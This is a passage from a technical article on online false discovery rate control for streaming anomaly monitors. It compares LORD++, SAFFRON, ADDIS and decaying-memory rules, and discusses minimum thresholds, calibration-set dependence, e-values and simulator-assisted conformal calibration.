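with natural logarithms. Javanmard and Montanari derived this sequence from the problem of detecting a shift in the mean of normally distributed data. They give the constant as about 0.0772. The smaller value lowers the thresholds by about 6% and does not affect the guarantee. A misprint in a later paper matters more. Rebjock and colleagues print "min" where the formula should have "max". Code copied from that version would set the first threshold to zero and shrink the later ones too quickly.

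The table shows the thresholds for α = 0.1 and W₀ = 0.05 when no item has yet raised an alarm. A conformal p-value from n calibration items cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so no alarm is possible if n is too small. The last column gives the smallest n that allows an alarm.

| Item number, with no alarm so far | Threshold | Calibration items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 399 |
| 10 | 0.00018 | about 5,500 |
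| 100 | 0.00002 | about 51,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000002 | about 555,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000002 | about 6.3 million |

With 999 calibration items, which is enough for a fixed threshold of 0.001, only the first item in the stream can raise an alarm, because the threshold for the second item is 0.00054, below the smallest possible p-value. If the first item doesn't raise an alarm, the monitor can never raise one. With 9,999 calibration items, the monitor can raise its first alarm only during the first 19 items, which is less than three minutes of traffic at 10,000 items a day.

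After a long stretch without alarms, the thresholds can become so small that the monitor can hardly detect anything, a failure that Ramdas and colleagues call alpha-death. Rebjock and colleagues consider it the biggest practical problem in using FDR rules for anomaly detection. The FDR guarantee does not indicate whether it will occur.

Some of this strictness is unavoidable when anomalies are rare. The condition on the running estimate implies that, once there has been an alarm, the average threshold cannot exceed α times the share of items that raise alarms. For the earlier stream with 10 anomalies a day and 60% power, that limit is about 1 in 15,000. But alpha-death adds to the strictness, because the threshold keeps falling during a quiet period even if anomalies are as likely as before.

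Changing the γ sequence helps only a little. If it decreases more slowly, later thresholds are higher but early ones are lower, because the total is fixed. Robertson and Wason (2018), in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, suggest rescaling the sequence when the number of tests has a known upper limit. For a monitor that restarts every day and reads 10,000 items, this makes each threshold about 2.8 times as high, but the last threshold on a day without alarms is still only about 0.00000045. The FDR guarantee also now covers each day separately instead of the whole stream.

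### Why SAFFRON and ADDIS rarely help

LORD++ counts every item's threshold against the budget, although only normal items can cause false alarms. SAFFRON estimates the total for normal items alone. It adds nothing for an item whose p-value is at most λ, and α_t/(1 − λ) for any other item. With the default λ of 1/2, a normal item with a uniformly distributed p-value adds 2α_t half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of α_t. Anomalies usually have small p-values and add nothing. This leaves more of the budget for later items, and the FDR bound still holds for independent p-values and monotone thresholds.

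SAFFRON saves at most the part of the budget that LORD++ would have used on anomalies. If 60% of items are anomalous, that part is roughly 60%, and SAFFRON can set thresholds about 2.5 times as high as those of LORD++. If 1% are anomalous, the thresholds can be only about 1% higher. With the γ sequence above, after 1,000 normal items and no alarms, SAFFRON's threshold would be about 0.0000019, compared with 0.0000018 for LORD++.

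Simulation results match this arithmetic. Ramdas and colleagues found that SAFFRON had clearly more power than LORD when anomalies were common but performed similarly when they were rare. Rebjock and colleagues report that SAFFRON and ADDIS typically improve on LORD only when more than half the items are anomalous, and then only slightly. When anomalies were rare in their simulated stream, all three performed equally poorly. SAFFRON also seems to depend more than LORD on independence. In a simulation by Robertson and Wason with correlated data and a 5% target, SAFFRON's FDR reached about 8%, while LORD++ stayed within the target.

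ADDIS (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) wastes less of the budget than SAFFRON when the p-values of normal items tend to be larger than uniform, as can happen when live traffic is more ordinary than the calibration set. Many of the p-values are then close to 1, and SAFFRON charges double for each. ADDIS ignores items with p-values above a second cutoff, τ. With the suggested values of λ = 1/4 and τ = 1/2, it charges 4α_t for a p-value between 1/4 and 1/2 and nothing for any other. Uniform p-values fall in that range a quarter of the time, so their average charge is again α_t. If most normal p-values are near 1, the average charge is lower and the budget lasts longer.

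Tian and Ramdas found that ADDIS had noticeably more power than the other two rules when normal p-values were larger than uniform, and almost as much when they were uniform. When the calibration set matches the live traffic well, normal p-values are nearly uniform, so ADDIS gains little power. Tian and Ramdas also proved that its mFDR bound holds even if the operator decides when to stop based on the alarms so far, as long as the expected stopping time is finite. The proofs require that, among normal items with p-values below τ, the rescaled value p/τ is itself a valid p-value, which is a stronger condition than ordinary validity.

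### When old alarms pay for new false ones

A monitor that has raised many alarms, by contrast, raises false ones too easily. Suppose a fault makes 1,000 items in a row anomalous, and a LORD++ monitor with the settings above flags them all. Its threshold for the next item is about 0.028, eleven times its starting value. If the fault then clears and the next 1,000 items are normal, the monitor raises about five false alarms on average, compared with about 0.014 for a newly started monitor.

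Every alarm since the fault cleared is false, but over the whole stream only about 5 of the 1,005 alarms are, far below the 10% target. The cumulative bound would have allowed more than a hundred false alarms in a row. Ramdas and colleagues call this piggybacking, because the later false alarms use wealth that earlier alarms earned. The guarantee is of little use to an engineer who joins after the fault has cleared.

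SAFFRON can loosen its thresholds even further. Robertson and Wason simulated 1,000 tests with a target FDR of 5%, giving each test an even chance of having a real effect, and SAFFRON's threshold sometimes rose above 0.05. LORD++ cannot set a threshold above its target FDR because the γ sequence adds up to at most 1.

Ramdas and colleagues demonstrated piggybacking in their 2017 paper with a simulated stream of 2,000 tests. Anomalies made up far more than half of the first 1,000 tests and far less than half of the second 1,000. They ran LORD++ and tracked a version of the FDR that gives more weight to recent alarms. This weighted FDR rose sharply after the switch, even though LORD++ controls the ordinary FDR over the whole stream. They expect the same pattern whenever a run of anomalies gives way to a run of normal items. The simulation used one abrupt switch, so an operator can't use it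 to predict how large the spike would be in a stream that changes gradually.

The paper attributes both alpha-death and piggybacking to the unlimited memory of LORD++, which gives an alarm from last year the same weight in the running estimate as one from a minute ago. It proposes instead bounding a decaying-memory FDR (mem-FDR), in which each alarm counts for less as it gets older.

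## Letting old alarms count for less

Under the scheme that Ramdas and colleagues propose, an alarm counts fully when it occurs, and its weight then shrinks by a factor δ with each new item. Let R_T be 1 if item T raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, and let F_T be 1 if item T raises a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The discounted numbers of alarms and of false alarms start at zero and follow

R_δ(T) = δ R_δ(T − 1) + R_T

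V_δ(T) = δ V_δ(T − 1) + F_T.

The decaying-memory FDR is then

mem-FDR(T) = E[V_δ(T) / max(R_δ(T), 1)].

Setting δ = 1 gives the ordinary FDR. Most published simulations use δ = 0.99, which halves an alarm's weight every 69 items, or about every ten minutes in the running example of 10,000 items a day. The weights of all past items add up to at most 1/(1 − δ), which is 100 for this δ, so the memory is effectively 100 items, or about 14 minutes.

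A conference reviewer of the paper by Ramdas and colleagues described mem-FDR as a natural adaptation of the exponentially weighted moving average, a standard tool for smoothing a series. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out the 1 in the denominator. Suppose a monitor raises a single alarm, and it is false. The ratio is 1 at that moment, but because of this term it falls to 0.5 after ten minutes and 0.01 after 66 minutes, even though the monitor has raised no true alarms.

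Rebjock and colleagues work mostly with a smoothed version, which adds a positive constant η to the number of alarms:

sFDR(T) = E[V_δ(T) / (R_δ(T) + η)].

The smoothed measure is more lenient because, with η = 1, a lone false alarm gives a ratio of 0.5 instead of 1. The denominator R_δ(T) + η is at most (1 + η) · max(R_δ(T), 1), so the mem-FDR is at most (1 + η) times the sFDR. Bounding the sFDR at 10% with η = 1 therefore guarantees only that the mem-FDR is at most 20%.

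### Decaying memory alone makes quiet periods worse

Ramdas and colleagues adapted LORD++ to the new measure by discounting the wealth that alarms earn. Until the first alarm, the thresholds of mem-LORD++ are the same as before, α_t = γ_t W₀. After it, they are

α_t = δ^{t−τ₁} [γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) γ_{t−τ₁}] + α (δ^{t−τ₂} γ_{t−τ₂} + δ^{t−τ₃} γ_{t−τ₃} + …).

This largely prevents piggybacking. In the earlier example of 1,000 normal items after a long fault, mem-LORD++ with δ = 0.99 starts with a threshold of 0.017 instead of 0.028. The threshold also falls much faster, so the monitor raises about 0.4 false alarms on average, compared with five for LORD++. In the simulation by Ramdas and colleagues, mem-LORD++ had a much smaller spike in mem-FDR than LORD++, but its power was somewhat lower after the anomalies became rare.

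But discounting old alarms lowers the threshold further during quiet periods. If the first alarm comes at item 100 and no other follows, the threshold falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ by item 1,100, which is 23,000 times lower than that of LORD++. A conformal p-value that small would require nearly seven billion calibration items.

A mem-LORD++ monitor that had never raised an alarm would have a threshold about 11,000 times higher at the same point. An extra alarm can therefore lower a later threshold. The proof of the mem-FDR bound requires monotone thresholds, so it does not cover mem-LORD++ in this form. The weaker bound on expected counts, E[V_δ(T)] ≤ α E[max(R_δ(T), 1)], does not need monotonicity and still holds for conditionally valid p-values.

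Because alpha-death remained a problem, Ramdas and colleagues suggested that the monitor abstain from testing when its wealth is too low and wait for the discounted number of alarms, R_δ, to decay. Once R_δ is small enough, the monitor resets everything to its starting values. In their simulation, 1% of hypotheses were anomalies. The monitor stopped testing when its wealth fell below 5% of the starting amount and restarted when R_δ fell below 0.1. Without abstention, mem-LORD++ lost its wealth and made no further discoveries, while the abstaining version recovered and detected anomalies again. They also mention restarting at fixed intervals, such as every financial quarter.

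Rebjock and colleagues object that a monitor that abstains cannot flag anything, even an item with an extremely small p-value, and that nobody has proved the FDR bound still holds after a restart. The first objection seems decisive for a security monitor. With δ = 0.99, R_δ takes 230 items to fall from 1 to below 0.1, so the monitor would be off for about 33 minutes and would miss any attack during that time. After the restart, the old false alarms can still add as much as 0.1 to the ratio, which is the whole amount a 10% target allows.

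(For companies running a series of experiments, the original setting of the 2017 paper, abstaining makes more sense. They can postpone an experiment, and Ramdas and colleagues suggest using the pause to find out why so many tests found nothing.)

### A threshold that never falls to zero

mem-LORD++ is stricter than it has to be. After the first alarm, it keeps the discounted sum of its thresholds below α R_δ(T), which shrinks towards zero when no alarms come. The definition of mem-FDR would allow α max(R_δ(T), 1), which never falls below α. Rebjock and colleagues use this unspent allowance to keep the threshold above a fixed minimum. Their rule for the smoothed measure is

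α_t = α η γ̃_t + α (δ^{t−τ₁} γ_{t−τ₁} + δ^{t−τ₂} γ_{t−τ₂} + …),

where the sum includes only alarms before item t. The new sequence γ̃ can be any positive, non-increasing sequence whose discounted sum, δ^{T−1} γ̃₁ + δ^{T−2} γ̃₂ + … + γ̃_T, never exceeds 1. They suggest

γ̃_t = max(γ_t, 1 − δ).

With the usual γ sequence and δ = 0.99, the discounted sum is about 1 − 0.96 × 0.99^T from the second item on, so the condition holds.

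The minimum follows directly. Since γ̃_t is at least 1 − δ and the terms from past alarms are never negative,

α_t ≥ α η (1 − δ).

With α = 0.1, η = 1 and δ = 0.99, the threshold never falls below 0.001, however long ago the last alarm was. This is the highest constant minimum the condition permits, because the discounted sum of a constant c approaches c/(1 − δ).

With conformal p-values, a monitor whose minimum threshold is 0.001 never needs more than 999 calibration items, whereas LORD++ needs about 6.3 million after 10,000 items without an alarm. Each alarm temporarily raises the threshold. After a lone alarm, the threshold is about 0.006 for the next item and about 0.002 for the one after that. During a long fault in which every item triggers an alarm, the threshold climbs to about 0.018.

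The proof that the sFDR stays below α has three steps.

1. Consider a normal item t. If its p-value is independent of all the others and the thresholds are monotone, the argument used for LORD++ applies with the new denominator:

   E[δ^{T−t} R_t / (R_δ(T) + η)] ≤ E[δ^{T−t} α_t / (R_δ(T) + η)].

   The thresholds are monotone because an alarm only ever adds a term to them.

2. Summing the left side over all normal items gives the sFDR. Summing the right side over all items, including the anomalies, can only make it larger. The sFDR is therefore at most the expected value of

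   (δ^{T−1} α₁ + δ^{T−2} α₂ + … + α_T) / (R_δ(T) + η).

3. It remains to show that the numerator is at most α (R_δ(T) + η). The terms with γ̃ contribute at most αη, by the condition on their discounted sum. An alarm at time τ raises the threshold of a later item t by α δ^{t−τ} γ_{t−τ}. Multiplying by that item's weight, δ^{T−t}, gives α δ^{T−τ} γ_{t−τ}. The γ values add up to at most 1, so the alarm contributes at most α δ^{T−τ} in total, which is α times its current weight. All alarms together contribute at most α R_δ(T).

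Rebjock and colleagues take these steps in a different order, extending the sum to all items before replacing alarms by thresholds. This would apply the inequality in step 1 to anomalies, where it can fail. Their theorem also assumes only conditionally valid p-values, but the inequality requires independence. Replacing alarms by thresholds first repairs the proof, provided independence is also assumed.

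For the mem-FDR without smoothing, the rule is

α_t = w₀ γ̃_t + (α − w₀) (δ^{t−τ₁} γ_{t−τ₁} + δ^{t−τ₂} γ_{t−τ₂} + …),

with w₀ between 0 and α. The minimum is then w₀(1 − δ), or 0.0005 with w₀ = 0.05. There are also decaying versions of SAFFRON and ADDIS. With their usual settings, the minimum thresholds are a half and a quarter of the LORD version's, so they need two and four times as many calibration items.

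The two measures are easy to confuse. In *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications*, Shiraishi, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the smoothed rule to a network of low-power sensors, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.99. They state that it keeps the mem-FDR below 10%, but the proof only guarantees a bound of 19.9%. The measured value did stay below 10% in their simulations. Their choice of η also lowers the minimum threshold to 0.00099. This doesn't affect their detector, which does not use conformal p-values, but a conformal monitor with 999 calibration items could not raise an alarm during quiet periods at that threshold.

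Some rules with a decaying memory have no such minimum. The rule in *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) controls the mem-FDR without assuming independence. It uses e-values, nonnegative scores whose expected value for a normal item, given the earlier decisions, is at most 1. The rule allocates a fraction of the remaining budget to each item, and alarms never replenish that budget. If no alarm occurs, the thresholds add up to at most α, so a budget of 0.1 would last for only 100 items at a threshold of 0.001. Given the same alarm history and the same fractions, the thresholds are never higher than those of the paper's rule without decay, although the paper presents the decaying rule as a remedy for alpha-death.

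*SCORE* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2026) gives such rules more budget by returning part of what an item used when its e-value exceeds the threshold. In the LORD version, only alarms return budget, so this does not help during a long quiet period.

### How the rule performed in tests

Rebjock and colleagues simulated streams in which between 0.01% and 90% of the points were anomalies. For each anomaly rate they generated 100 streams of 20,000 points, with a target of 10% and δ = 0.99. They calculated the p-values from the true distribution of normal points, which removes any error from the forecasting model. As anomalies became rarer, the power of the ordinary rules fell quickly to zero. The decaying versions of LORD and SAFFRON still detected a substantial share of the anomalies and kept the discounted FDR under control.

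However, they lost precision, which the paper says was to be expected. At the lowest anomaly rate, a stream of 20,000 points contains two anomalies on average. With η = 1, the minimum threshold of 0.001 produces about 20 false alarms, so even if a detector found both anomalies, about 91% of its alarms would be false. The ordinary rules looked more precise in the same test, but only because they raised hardly any alarms.

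The second test used the Server Machine Dataset, a collection of measurements from computer servers in which 4.16% of the time points are labelled anomalous. A simple forecaster modelled each measurement as normally distributed, with the mean and standard deviation of the preceding points. None of the rules kept the ordinary FDR very close to its target, but all of them kept the discounted FDR much closer. The decaying rules had more power than the ordinary rules when the target was low, and also when compared at the same realised FDR.

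This test is weak evidence about the guarantee, because the p-values did not meet its assumptions. The forecaster was not designed to remove dependence over time. Each time point was also given the smallest p-value from its separate measurements, which is not a valid p-value. With ten independent measurements, for example, the smallest p-value falls below 0.001 for about 1% of normal time points. Rebjock and colleagues also consider public data sets of this kind unrealistic because they contain too many anomalies, and say that a decaying memory would not be useful on them.

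Someone choosing a method may care more about a comparison in the appendix, where the decaying rules achieved about the same combinations of precision and recall as fixed thresholds on simulated data. According to the paper, the advantage of the decaying rules is that users can choose the precision in advance. But when anomalies are rare, users can't choose in advance the precision that an analyst experiences.

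### Why most alarms can still be false

In the running example, a fixed threshold of 0.001 gives about 10 false alarms and 6 true ones a day, so 62% of alarms are false. Rebjock's rule with α = 0.1, η = 1 and δ = 0.99 behaves almost identically, because its temporary threshold increases after alarms add only about 0.3 false alarms a day. Yet at the 0.001 threshold, the sFDR is about 6%, and even the mem-FDR is just under 10%.

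The difference arises because the two quantities are averaged over different sets of times. The bound applies to a time T chosen without looking at the alarms. With 16 alarms a day, the average gap between them is 90 minutes, while the memory is only 14 minutes. About half the time, the last alarm was more than 66 minutes ago, so every earlier alarm has less than 1% of its original weight and the ratio is close to zero. These quiet stretches pull the average down.

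An analyst looks at the monitor when it raises an alarm. Averaging the mem-FDR ratio over only the moments just after an alarm gives 62%, the same as the ordinary false share. Hennhöfer and colleagues state the operational question as "Among all alerts, what fraction turns out to be false alarms?" The discounted measure gives this fraction only when alarms come often enough to keep R_δ well above 1, but Shiraishi and colleagues still describe it as the fraction of declared anomalies that were normal.

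At its minimum threshold, the rule in fact gives a bound on the false-positive rate under another name. Suppose a monitor always uses the same threshold c. The expected discounted number of false alarms is at most c/(1 − δ), and therefore

sFDR(T) ≤ E[V_δ(T)] / η ≤ c / (η(1 − δ)).

With c = αη(1 − δ), the right side is α. This calculation does not assume independence. The monitor satisfies the 10% bound even if the stream contains only normal items, in which case every alarm is false.

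No rule with a positive minimum threshold can bound the ordinary FDR for every endless stream. In a stream of only normal items, the ordinary FDR is the probability that the monitor has raised at least one alarm. If normal p-values are independent and exactly uniform, a threshold of 0.001 pushes that probability above 10% after 106 items, or about 15 minutes. Unless the operator knows more about the stream, they have to give up either the minimum threshold or the guarantee on the ordinary FDR. Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023), in *FDR Control for Online Anomaly Detection*, still aim to control the ordinary FDR of a whole time series by controlling a modified FDR locally.

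### Choosing δ and η

Rebjock and colleagues leave the choice of δ open, although they expect it to affect performance noticeably. The table shows its effect in the running example, with a target of α = 0.1 and η = 1 throughout. Power at stricter thresholds has to come from a model in which normal items and anomalies each have normally distributed scores, with the distributions chosen to match the 80% power at a threshold of 0.01 and the 60% at 0.001.

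| δ | Memory (items) | Minimum threshold | Calibration items needed | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 99 | 100 | 8.0 | 93% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.001 | 999 | 10 | 6.0 | 62% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9,999 | 1 | 4.1 | 20% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.00001 | 99,999 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 4% |

All four monitors have the same guarantee, an sFDR of at most 10%, but the share of their alarms that are false ranges from 4% to 93%. The table leaves out the temporary increases after alarms. These increases add less than one false alarm a day in every row and matter only in the last row, where they raise the share of false alarms to about 7%.

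With 1,000 anomalies a day instead of 10, the monitor with δ = 0.99 would raise roughly 20 false alarms and 670 true ones, so only 3% of its alarms would be false.

A shorter memory makes a monitor look better if one counts only detections. Shiraishi and colleagues compared δ = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 and found that smaller values, which shorten the memory, detected more anomalies. They attribute this to the greater weight on recent decisions. The minimum threshold is also twenty times as high at 0.8 as at 0.99. At 0.8, that minimum would produce about 200 false alarms a day in a stream of 10,000 mostly normal daily items.

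Lowering the constant η also lowers the minimum threshold. At δ = 0.99, reducing η from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect on the minimum as raising δ to 0.999. Increasing η to 10 raises the minimum to 0.01, which allows 100 false alarms a day under a nominal 10% bound. A claim that a monitor controls the sFDR at 10% therefore means little without the values of δ and η.

A simple check shows whether the bound is informative about real alarms. At the minimum threshold, the monitor raises about αη false alarms per memory length. For these to make up no more than a share α of all alarms, there must be at least (1 − α)η true alarms per memory length on average. With α = 0.1 and η = 1, that is 0.9 true alarms. At six true alarms a day, the memory would have to cover 1,500 items, so δ would be about 0.9993 and the minimum threshold would be 1 in 15,000. This matches the fixed threshold calculated earlier,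 and both calculations assume that power stays at 60%.

It seems best to start with the number of false alarms the team can handle on a day without anomalies. If it can handle one false alarm per 10,000 items, the minimum threshold should be 0.0001. That requires at least 9,999 calibration items, and about a million to keep the actual false-positive rate within roughly 10% of the intended rate.

The operator can then choose δ based on how long the monitor should stay more sensitive after an alarm. A memory of 100 items suits incidents that last minutes. A longer memory helps with slower incidents but leaves more room for false alarms after they end. The other choices determine η. For example, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, a minimum of 0.0001 requires η = 0.1.

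If anomalies are rare and do not come in clusters, the increases after alarms help little, and a fixed threshold at the minimum works nearly as well with fewer assumptions. The operator should then report the threshold's false-positive rate and, separately, an estimate of the share of alarms that are false.

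## Calibration data that are reused, scarce, contaminated or dependent

The FDR proofs for LORD++ and for Rebjock's decaying rule require each normal item's p-value to be independent of all the others. Deployed monitors rarely meet this condition, because most rank every new item against the same calibration set and many process measurements in which each reading resembles the one before. Giving every item its own calibration set would remove the dependence caused by sharing one, but with 10,000 items a day and a threshold of 0.001, it would take about 10 million fresh normal items a day.

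### One calibration set for the whole stream

If a calibration set happens to contain few high-scoring items, all the p-values computed from it tend to be too small. The effect is almost invisible in any two items, since p-values that share n calibration items have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2). Over a stream it matters more, because each false alarm is a sign that the cutoff is too low. Suppose the cutoff is the ℓ-th highest calibration score, and m normal items have since produced k false alarms. If the items are independent and their scores continuous, the next normal item triggers an alarm with probability

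(ℓ + k) / (n + 1 + m).

With 999 calibration items and a threshold of 0.001, ℓ is 1. The first normal item triggers an alarm with probability 1/1,000. If it does, the second triggers one with probability 2/1,001, about twice the threshold. Conditional validity therefore fails after an alarm, which is a bad time because LORD++ then raises its threshold.

Within a batch, the dependence created by a shared calibration set does not break the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's bound on the FDR. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values from a shared calibration set are positively dependent when scores are continuous. Roughly, a larger p-value for one normal item never makes smaller p-values more likely for the other items. Benjamini and Yekutieli had shown in 2001 that the procedure still bounds the FDR under such dependence. The reason is easiest to see in a batch of only normal items,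 where the FDR is the chance of at least one alarm. A shared calibration set concentrates false alarms in fewer batches, which lowers that chance.

The theorem applies to a procedure that uses all the p-values at once. It does not cover a monitor whose thresholds depend on earlier alarms, so it cannot replace the independence assumption in the online proofs.

LORD++ can control the FDR if the p-values are corrected for the possibility of an unlucky calibration set. Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of independent new items are independent of each other, so they only need to be made valid for that particular set. The correction does this with probability at least 1 − δ, and whenever it succeeds, LORD++ keeps the FDR below α. Averaged over all calibration sets, the FDR is at most α + δ. The correction requires a larger calibration set.

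A growing calibration set, like the one in Laxhammar and Falkman's 2011 detector, produces exactly independent p-values if the stream contains only exchangeable normal items and the monitor breaks ties at random. This is because the order of the earlier items gives no information about where the next one will rank. The p-values are no longer fully independent once the stream contains anomalies, because the anomalies' p-values depend on which items are in the calibration set.

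Keeping the threshold constant avoids much of this trouble, because the smoothed-FDR bound for a constant threshold does not require independence. However, the bound holds only on average over calibration sets.

### When neighbouring items resemble each other

In a time series, dependence comes from the items themselves. Rebjock and colleagues handle the case where it has a limited range. They assume that each p-value is independent of all those more than L steps earlier. This is plausible if a forecaster that uses the last L readings captures the dependence in the data. Their rule then delays the reward from each alarm by L steps:

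α_t = α η γ̃_t + α (δ^{t−τ₁−L} γ_{t−τ₁−L} + δ^{t−τ₂−L} γ_{t−τ₂−L} + …).

The threshold for item t now depends only on alarms more than L steps old, which are independent of the item's p-value. A normal item therefore triggers an alarm with probability at most E[α_t]. Adding up the discounted probabilities bounds the expected number of false alarms, and with it a decaying version of the marginal FDR:

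mFDR(T) = E[V_δ(T)] / (E[R_δ(T)] + η) ≤ α.

The argument does not extend to the expected ratio, because R_δ(T) includes the alarms of neighbouring items, which may depend on item t. The numerator and denominator can therefore no longer be separated. Rebjock and colleagues point out that the mFDR is known to behave like the FDR over many time steps. This gives little assurance when the memory decays, because at δ = 0.99 the measure covers only about 100 items however long the monitor runs.

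The printed formula also needs a small correction. It starts discounting an alarm only when the delay ends, so the alarm can contribute as much as δ^{−L} times the amount allowed in the proof. Discounting from the time of the alarm, with δ^{t−τ} in place of δ^{t−τ−L}, restores the bound. The difference is negligible unless the delay L is long compared with the memory.

When anomalies are rare, the delay has little effect because the minimum threshold stays the same. With L = 60 in the running example, the monitor becomes more sensitive about nine minutes after an alarm, so shorter incidents do not benefit. Choosing L is harder, because if the forecaster misses a daily cycle, its errors recur at the same hour each day and L would have to be at least 10,000. No finite L is enough for a shared calibration set.

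If dependence can take any form, the standard remedy is to divide the threshold at step T by the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T. Rebjock and colleagues reject this for long streams because the sum grows without limit, which pushes the thresholds towards zero. But the sum grows slowly, reaching 9.8 after 10,000 items, or one day of the running example, and 15.7 after a year. For a threshold of 0.001, the correction would raise the minimum number of calibration items from 999 to about 9,800 after a day and 15,700 after a year. A further reduction by a factor of ten or more would be a much bigger problem for LORD++, whose thresholds already become very small in quiet periods.

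The same penalty applies in the batch setting. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values*, list the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's guarantees under different kinds of dependence. With a 10% target, the bound on the false discovery rate is 10% for independent or positively dependent p-values and about 55% under a weak form of negative dependence. Under arbitrary dependence, the bound is the target multiplied by the harmonic sum, which for 10,000 items gives a nearly worthless 98%.

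Krönert, Célisse and Hattab apply a Benjamini–Hochberg-type procedure to one short stretch of the series at a time and bound the mFDR of each stretch, instead of keeping a budget over the whole stream. The mFDR suits this approach because expected counts can be added. If the expected number of false alarms is at most α times the expected number of alarms in every stretch, the same holds for the whole series. In a long series with enough alarms, the share of alarms that are false then tends to settle near the mFDR. FDRs do not combine in this way, as the example of days with one alarm and days with a hundred showed.

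They also found that the size of the calibration set strongly affects the result, and they give a rule for choosing it. Part of the reason is that a lone anomaly in a stretch of m items needs a p-value of α/m or less to be flagged, which takes at least m/α − 1 calibration items, or 999 for m = 100 and α = 0.1. Conformal p-values from n calibration items also move in steps of 1/(n + 1), so the limits αi/m are effectively rounded down unless α(n + 1)/m is a whole number.

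An mFDR bound without an added constant cannot hold for every stream. If all items are normal, every alarm is false, so the ratio is 1 whenever an alarm is possible. A method with such a bound has to assume that anomalies occur often enough, and the operator of a monitor that rarely raises alarms doesn't know whether they do.

### E-values and arbitrary dependence

E-values make the harmonic penalty unnecessary. The rule e-LOND, which Ziyu Xu and Aaditya Ramdas published in 2024, raises an alarm when

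e_t ≥ 1/α_t, with α_t = α γ_t (R(t − 1) + 1),

where R(t − 1) is the number of earlier alarms and the γ values add up to at most 1. The proof is short:

1. If a normal item t triggers an alarm, then 1 ≤ α_t e_t, so its contribution to the FDP, 1/R(T), is at most α_t e_t / R(T).
2. The alarm at t itself makes R(T) at least R(t − 1) + 1, so α_t / R(T) is at most α γ_t.
3. The item therefore adds at most α γ_t E[e_t] ≤ α γ_t to the FDR, and all normal items together add at most α.

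No step involves the relation between different items. Each e-value only needs a mean of at most 1 when its own item is normal, so a shared calibration set is allowed. One suitable e-value for positive scores is

e = (n + 1) s / (s + sum of the calibration scores).

By exchangeability, a normal item's expected share of the total score is 1/(n + 1), which makes the expected value of e exactly 1.

Using e-values reduces the monitor's power to detect anomalies. In the earlier example with nine calibration scores, an item that scored 6.0 had a p-value of 0.1, which could pass a threshold of 0.1. An e-value must reach 10 to pass the same threshold, and this item's e-value is only 2.2. This type of e-value can never exceed n + 1, and it gets close only if the item's score is much larger than the sum of the calibration scores. Transforming the scores beforehand, for example by exponentiating them,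 can help. The thresholds also shrink during periods without alarms, so later items need larger e-values. With α = 0.1 and the usual γ sequence, an item needs an e-value of about 278,000 after 1,000 items without an alarm.

An e-value must have a mean of at most 1 on normal data, and a statistic intended as an e-value can easily fail this requirement. Shiraishi and colleagues estimate a spike rate from a sensor's signal, then take the ratio of how well that rate and the normal rate explain the same signal. They never let the estimate fall below the normal rate, so the ratio is never below 1 and its mean on normal data has to exceed 1. With their settings of 50 time slots, a normal rate of 10% and no transmission errors, the mean is about 7.9.

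With a single sensor, their false-alarm bound still holds, but for a different reason. By Chernoff's inequality, the reciprocal of this ratio is a valid p-value, and the simulated time frames are independent, so Rebjock's proof applies. But the method does not have the protection against dependence that a real e-value would give. The argument also fails when the monitor averages the ratios of several sensors.

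### Stretching scarce data with a simulator

Some operators have too few normal items to train a score and calibrate it on separate data. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) covers methods for this case, and Hennhöfer and colleagues include data-efficient calibration options in their package. In the cross-conformal method, several models are each trained on part of the data and used to score the rest, so every item is used for both training and calibration. The guarantee is weaker because an average of valid p-values is in general valid only after doubling. These methods add little if the score comes from a model trained on other data, since all the normal items can then be used for calibration.

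Synthetic data offer another way out. C-PP-COAD, a method from 2025, uses a simulator to decide when real calibration data are worth collecting. It also takes account of context, such as a machine's operating mode or a patient's age group, and compares each item only with normal items from the same context. For every new item, it goes through five steps:

1. The monitor observes the item and its context, and computes the anomaly score.
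2. The simulator generates normal items for that context. The monitor ranks the new item among them to get a synthetic p-value Q, which may be invalid because simulated data differ from real data.
3. With probability 1 − γQ, the monitor collects a fresh batch of real normal items from the same context. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the γ sequence in the thresholds. A suspicious item has a small Q, so it almost always leads to real data.
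4. If the monitor collected real data, it computes the real conformal p-value P and uses P/(1 − γ). Otherwise it uses Q.
5. It raises an alarm if the result is at most the threshold from Rebjock's decaying LORD rule.

Xu and colleagues prove that the output of steps 3 and 4, which they call an active p-value, is valid however bad Q is and however Q depends on P. The monitor can decide whether to collect real data by drawing a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, and collecting when U > γQ. If it does not collect data, it reports Q, which is then at least U/γ. The reported value is therefore never below the smaller of U/γ and P/(1 − γ). For a normal item, U/γ is at most s with probability at most γs, and P/(1 − γ) is at most s with probability at most (1 − γ)s. These probabilities add up to s, so the reported value is at most s with probability at most s, as a p-value requires.

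Xu and colleagues also have a version that leaves P undivided, but it requires Q to be independent of P and to have a known distribution for normal items. A monitor cannot use it here because both p-values come from ranking the same score.

C-PP-COAD guarantees that the smoothed decaying FDR stays at or below α at every step, for any sequence of contexts and any scoring function. The guarantee requires the items to be independent given the contexts, and each real calibration batch to be fresh and drawn from the normal data of the current context. It therefore does not cover dependent time series, reused calibration sets, or normal data that change within a context.

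### How much real data the simulator saves

A larger γ lets the monitor skip collecting real data for more items, but P must then be smaller to trigger an alarm. If Q is uniform for normal items, the monitor skips a share γ/2 of them, which is never more than half. The alarm threshold for P is multiplied by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.5, the monitor skips a quarter of normal items and needs a P half as large.

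C-PP-COAD sets γ for each context by checking the synthetic p-values on held-out normal items. D is the largest amount by which the share of p-values at or below some u exceeds u, and

γ = exp(−5D)

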